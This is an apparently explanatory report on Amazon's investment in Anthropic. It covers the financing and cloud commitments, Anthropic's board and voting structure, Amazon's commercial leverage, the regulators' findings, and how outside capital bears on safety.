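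Anthropic has not published the share of its training that runs on each supplier's chips. The spending commitments cannot be used to determine that share for 2026, because they combine training with inference and cover capacity that suppliers have yet to build. "Primary" is therefore best read as a status that Amazon and Anthropic agreed on, not as a measured share of the work.

### How much of the money returns to Amazon

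Critics call deals like this one, in which part of a supplier's investment comes back to it as revenue, circular financing. Patel and colleagues made this point within two weeks of the second investment, writing that the $4 billion would in effect go back into Project Rainier and that Trainium2 had no other major customers yet.

The criticism had merit in 2024. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $1 billion at the start of 2025, so Amazon's $4 billion equalled about four years of sales at that rate. Anthropic could not have paid for a cluster like Rainier from revenue alone. Amazon was financing much of the demand for its own chip, which made Anthropic's use of Trainium weaker evidence that the chip could win customers on its merits. The companies have not disclosed how much of the $4 billion Anthropic spent at AWS.

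The argument explains much less of the spending now. At an average of $11 billion a year, Anthropic will take about 20 months to pay AWS as much as the $18 billion Amazon has invested, and the contract's total minimum is six times that. Even if Anthropic drew the remaining $15 billion of Amazon's 2026 facility, Amazon's money would cover only 30 percent of the minimum.

Customers can now pay for most of the rest. Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about six times the average quarterly minimum for AWS. Some of that revenue came through AWS, which sells Claude to its own customers and keeps a fee, but the money originally came from those customers rather than from Amazon's investment.

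Circular financing also does not give Amazon free revenue, because AWS has to buy chips, build data centres and pay for electricity before it can charge Anthropic, and Anthropic uses the computing to make a product that it sells. Amazon does not need the revenue to make its sales look healthy either. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that Anthropic's yearly commitment equals about 1.5 percent of Amazon's total. The commitment matters more to AWS's future orders, since the $110 billion equals about 19 percent of the $578 billion that AWS customers had committed to spend as of 30 September 2026.

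Broadcom's financing is closer to the critics' description. Broadcom agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion, Rijo reported, through notes that fund the rent on Anthropic's chips. The 9 percent interest is added to the debt instead of being due in cash. Amazon's loans had no published link to particular bills.

A more lasting problem is that Amazon's investment and its cloud orders both depend on Anthropic. Anthropic spent 58% of its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. It must pay $69.8 billion over the following year, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments to help cover those payments. But Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's spending is fixed even though its customers can leave at any time.

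If demand for Claude fell sharply, AWS could struggle to collect what Anthropic owed just as Amazon's notes and shares in Anthropic lost value. The investment is the larger risk, since Amazon valued it at $238.7 billion at the end of September, more than twice the minimum Anthropic has promised to spend with AWS over ten years.

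## What influence the investment gives Amazon

Amazon's investment in Anthropic gives it no vote, and Amazon elects none of Anthropic's directors. It has more leverage as a business partner because it supplies computing power, sells Claude to its own customers and competes with Anthropic in AI models.

### Who elects Anthropic's board

Anthropic's voting structure has changed a great deal since the second investment. In 2023, the company had created the Long-Term Benefit Trust and given it Class T shares, which elect directors but have no economic value. The Trust was to elect one of five directors at first, then two, and finally three, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an article by the Trust's outside lawyers on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

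Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the Trust gaining the power to elect directors in stages, based on dates and on how much money the company raised. New investment could therefore let the Trust elect a majority of the board sooner, if Amazon's convertible notes counted towards the fundraising targets. The Trust was due to elect a majority by 2027, but it is unclear how many directors it could elect in November 2024.

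Anthropic's founders had no extra voting power at that time. In August 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that planned founders' stock would give the company's leaders such power for the first time.

By early October 2026, Anthropic's board had seven seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous forum writer loops (2026), used the company's charter to work out who could fill them. The Trust could elect four directors, although one of those seats was vacant. Common shareholders could elect two, and investors with voting preferred stock could elect one. Amazon's preferred stock was nonvoting, so Amazon had no part in choosing even the investors' director.

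The current structure dates from the listing in November. A company owned by the seven founders holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the Trust's directors, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). Class A shareholders, including the public, hold the other 49.9%. If most of the founders cannot agree, their share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share lapses once their company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

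| Holder | November 2024 | Early October 2026 | Since the listing on 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | A number of directors due to rise from one to three of five | Four of seven directors | A majority of directors |
| Founders | No extra votes | No extra votes | 50.1% of the vote on other matters, including the remaining directors |
| Amazon | No votes | No votes | No votes |

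Amazon does not choose the trustees either, since they elect their own successors. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) describes them as independent of management and investors. Their separation from management is not absolute, since one trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer.

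The Trust acts mainly through the directors it picks and the advice it gives. It has no authority over Anthropic's daily management or strategy, according to the stock market filing cited in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

### Whether Amazon's shares can gain votes

Amazon's Class N stock generally becomes voting Class A stock only when Amazon sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, who then holds the votes instead of Amazon. Amazon cannot gain votes by moving the shares to one of its own subsidiaries.

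Even a very large sale of new Class A shares would leave the founders' majority intact, because it would only divide the 49.9% among more holders. The buyers would have more influence if the founders' share lapsed, because Class A holders would then decide the elections that the Trust does not control.

Class N holders vote where the law requires it. Delaware law, for example, generally gives a class of shareholders a vote on charter amendments that would harm its rights. These votes protect the value of Amazon's stock but give Amazon no say in how Anthropic trains or releases its models.

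Amazon's other known rights come from its first investment. They were to be consulted on significant business issues and to make a counteroffer if control of Anthropic might change. According to the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), Amazon could also advise Anthropic's management and raise concerns about those issues, though the CMA redacted the details. It is unclear whether these rights extended to the second investment or survived the listing. The counteroffer right would matter less now because no bidder can gain a majority of the votes while the founders keep their share.

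### Whether shareholders can override the Trust

Critics have long argued that the Trust is weaker than it looks. The essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* noted that a supermajority of stockholders can change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and that long-standing shareholders with a large enough stake could go to court to enforce the trust agreement. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported on a Harvard law paper that treated the investors' power to end the Trust as a "kill switch" but still judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's.

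Anthropic had itself disclosed the provision. The Trust's lawyers defended it as "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees' actions that also protected stockholders. A failsafe is reasonable for an untested institution, but this one meant that the trustees' independence lasted only as long as enough shareholders accepted it.

How much this power helped Amazon depended on the size of the supermajority and on whether nonvoting stock counted towards it. Anthropic kept the trust agreement secret for years. In the charter, loops found no way for shareholders to overrule the Trust, and inferred that any such power must be in the agreement. On 22 October 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still said the Trust could block important decisions under undisclosed rules. Four days later, Anthropic published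 the trust agreement with its stock market filing, as Rijo reported.

The 2026 structure moves the power to override the Trust away from outside investors. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the founders can overrule the Trust if employees join them. Employees vote through Class E stock, which has no economic value, carries a vote only on limited matters and disappears if its holder goes to work for a competitor. Outside shareholders have at most 49.9% of the general vote, so they cannot win even a simple majority without the founders.

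The Trust can therefore still be overruled, but now only by Anthropic insiders. Amazon might have had some influence over a shareholder vote on the Trust in 2024, if nonvoting stock counted, but it appears to have none now.

### Amazon's commercial leverage

Anthropic depended heavily on Amazon's money in November 2024. Amazon's second investment was more than ten times Anthropic's 2024 revenue, which was $386 million according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). It brought the total Amazon had provided or promised to $8 billion, almost 60% of the roughly $13.7 billion Anthropic had raised.

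By June 2026 Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion, and Amazon's $18 billion made up no more than about an eighth of that. A threat by Amazon to stop investing would have been serious in 2024 but would have much less force today.

Amazon's control over computing capacity matters more now because Anthropic has committed at least $110 billion to AWS and needs the data centres to open on time. In its prospectus, quoted by Lichtenberg, Anthropic warns that cloud providers may put their own needs first, or those of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". Amazon invested in one such competitor, OpenAI, in 2026. A delay at AWS would also hold up money from Amazon's 2026 financing facility.

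Anthropic's main protection is to buy from many suppliers. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the prospectus as saying that Anthropic manages its chips as "a single, fungible pool from multiple strategic partners". The AWS minimum is only about an eighth of Anthropic's total computing commitments. But a flexible pool helps only if other suppliers have chips to spare. Anthropic could not replace several gigawatts of AWS capacity in a few weeks, so Amazon could do real damage in the short term, despite Anthropic's long-term alternatives.

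Anthropic also depends on cloud marketplaces. Many companies buy Claude through their existing Amazon, Google or Microsoft accounts, and the cloud provider keeps a fee. Lichtenberg reported that these sales brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue from January to September 2026, up from 11% in 2023. They rose from under $5 million in 2023 to nearly $15 billion in those nine months. These figures combine all the cloud providers, so Amazon's share is smaller.

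Amazon could use this position to seek higher fees or to promote other models on Bedrock. But Anthropic signs contracts directly with marketplace customers, so it knows who they are and could try to keep them if a cloud provider stopped selling Claude. All three major clouds offer Claude, so Amazon would risk sending customers to Google or Microsoft if it made the model harder to buy.

Amazon also learns about Anthropic's business. According to the prospectus, as quoted by Lichtenberg, cloud providers can see Anthropic's prices and contract terms on their own marketplaces, and may gain insight into its operations that helps their competing efforts. Through the joint work on Trainium, Amazon's chip designers also get feedback from Claude's training workloads. Orders for future capacity probably give Amazon some idea of the scale of Anthropic's plans.

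This information is sensitive because Amazon sells its own Nova models in competition with Claude and owns part of OpenAI. Anthropic's prospectus says its cloud partners "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors" and calls the resulting conflicts of interest "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". These overlapping roles already exist, unlike many of the remote dangers that companies list in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits.

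Amazon has a strong reason not to use its leverage to damage Anthropic, because its shares in the company were worth about $161 billion at the listing price, not counting the notes it has yet to convert. Its investment in OpenAI weakens that reason a little, since Amazon would recover part of its loss if Anthropic's customers moved to OpenAI. Amazon is more likely to press for better terms or priority for its chips than to try to cripple Anthropic.

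### What regulators found

Britain's CMA did not rule on whether Amazon had influence over Anthropic, although its decision is often described as clearing the partnership. The CMA issued the decision on 27 September 2024, eight weeks before the second investment, and considered only the first $4 billion.

The CMA can investigate a deal in depth only if two companies have ceased to be distinct and the deal is large enough in Britain. Companies can cease to be distinct without a takeover if one gains "material influence" over the other's commercial policy. The CMA looks at the whole relationship, not just at votes, to decide whether this has happened. It wrote that consultation rights could contribute to such influence in some circumstances, as could a contract that made an AI developer dependent on a cloud provider. Amazon maintained throughout that it had gained no material influence.

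The deal was too small to qualify for review under British merger rules. Anthropic's British turnover was not above £70 million, and the CMA found no product or service for which the two companies together had at least 25% of British supply. Meeting either test would have been enough, but the deal met neither, so the CMA did not need to decide whether Amazon had influence over Anthropic.

Anthropic's UK sales would almost certainly exceed the £70 million threshold today. They would have to make up less than about 0.3% of its 2026 revenue to stay below the threshold. But the CMA probably cannot reopen the 2024 investment on that basis, because it generally has four months to refer a completed deal after the facts become known.

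The FTC's staff report of January 2025 examined Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, and Microsoft's with OpenAI. The staff were concerned that such deals could affect other companies' access to computing power and engineers, and make it harder for AI developers to change cloud providers. They also warned that cloud companies could get sensitive technical and business information that others lacked. The report was a study, not an enforcement case, so it did not decide whether Amazon had broken the law.

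When Anthropic listed, Lina Khan, who had opened that inquiry as head of the FTC, told Axios in November 2026 that the cloud companies' stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators, Lichtenberg reported. Anthropic also acknowledges the conflicts in its prospectus, but neither the prospectus nor Khan's comment identifies a decision that Amazon changed.

### Evidence that Amazon has used its influence

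The best evidence of Amazon's influence is Anthropic's use of Amazon's chips. The Information, citing a single source, reported in 2024 that Amazon wanted Anthropic to use more of them, and Anthropic later used more than a million. But Trainium2's price and memory bandwidth also gave Anthropic its own reasons to use the chips.

The companies' filings, the CMA's decision and the press coverage of the listing describe no case in which Amazon tried to change an Anthropic decision about safety, model releases or public policy.

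Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the US Department of Defense was an obvious occasion for Amazon to pressure the company. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), the dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Amazon sells Claude to government customers through AWS, so it had a commercial interest in a settlement.

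The same filings and coverage contain no allegation that Amazon asked Anthropic to back down. Anthropic was still fighting the designation in court in October 2026, so any private pressure had not made it give up. This is only weak evidence that Amazon stayed out of the dispute, because investors usually raise such concerns in private, and the consultation right that the CMA described gave Amazon a way to do so.

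Anthropic's other deals are stronger evidence of its independence. It committed more money to Google than to AWS, signed large contracts with Microsoft and SpaceX, and sells Claude on the clouds that compete most directly with Amazon's. Amazon either did not try to stop these deals or could not.

### Outside capital and safety

Amazon's money could affect safety even if Amazon never gives Anthropic an instruction. Training advanced models requires expensive computing capacity, which Anthropic has to reserve years ahead and pay for whether or not it uses it. Anthropic needs fast-growing sales to cover those bills, and a model brings in no revenue while its release is delayed. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026 and had an operating loss of $567 million,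 after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before.

Competition adds to this pressure. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's filing makes recursive self-improvement, using AI to build better AI, the core of its business plan and says the company will lose to its rivals without it. He concluded that Anthropic would not slow development of the most advanced models on its own. He thought the Trust looked like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. Its four current members are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a physicist.

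The argument for taking the money is that Anthropic can study the risks of the most advanced models only if it can afford to build them. A company that stayed small would have less to study and less influence on its industry. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* puts solving the technical problems of AI safety first among the company's measures of success, followed by making safety a universal practice backed by law. Anthropic set these goals and assessed its own progress, so the report is better evidence of what the company intends than of what Amazon's money achieved.

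The disagreement is about what would have happened without Anthropic at the frontier. If Anthropic's research and example make other developers more careful, the investment may have reduced the overall risk. If Anthropic's main effect is to give OpenAI and Google another strong rival, the investment helped speed up the race. Amazon presented the second effect as a benefit when it responded to the CMA's decision. A spokesperson said that its investment was "helping to spur entry and competition in generative AI", according to the Jersey Evening Post's *Competition regulator clears Amazon’s partnership with AI firm Anthropic*. More competition is good for customers, but people who worry about a race want to avoid it.

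Having several suppliers makes it harder for Amazon to dictate terms to Anthropic, but every new contract adds to what Anthropic must earn, and all the suppliers benefit when Anthropic uses more computing power. The voting structure keeps Amazon and public shareholders from forcing the board to put profit first, but Anthropic still has to pay its bills, and the structure leaves a small group of founders and directors to decide how to respond to that pressure.

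The second investment probably made Anthropic move faster, since it helped pay for much larger training runs when the company had little revenue. Today the pressure to move fast comes mostly from Anthropic's total commitments and its competitors, and much less from Amazon alone. Anthropic can also resist that pressure more easily than in 2024, because its cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026 would cover nearly two years of computing payments at the rate due over the following year. It could afford to delay a model for safety reasons, though it might lose customers if the delay was long.
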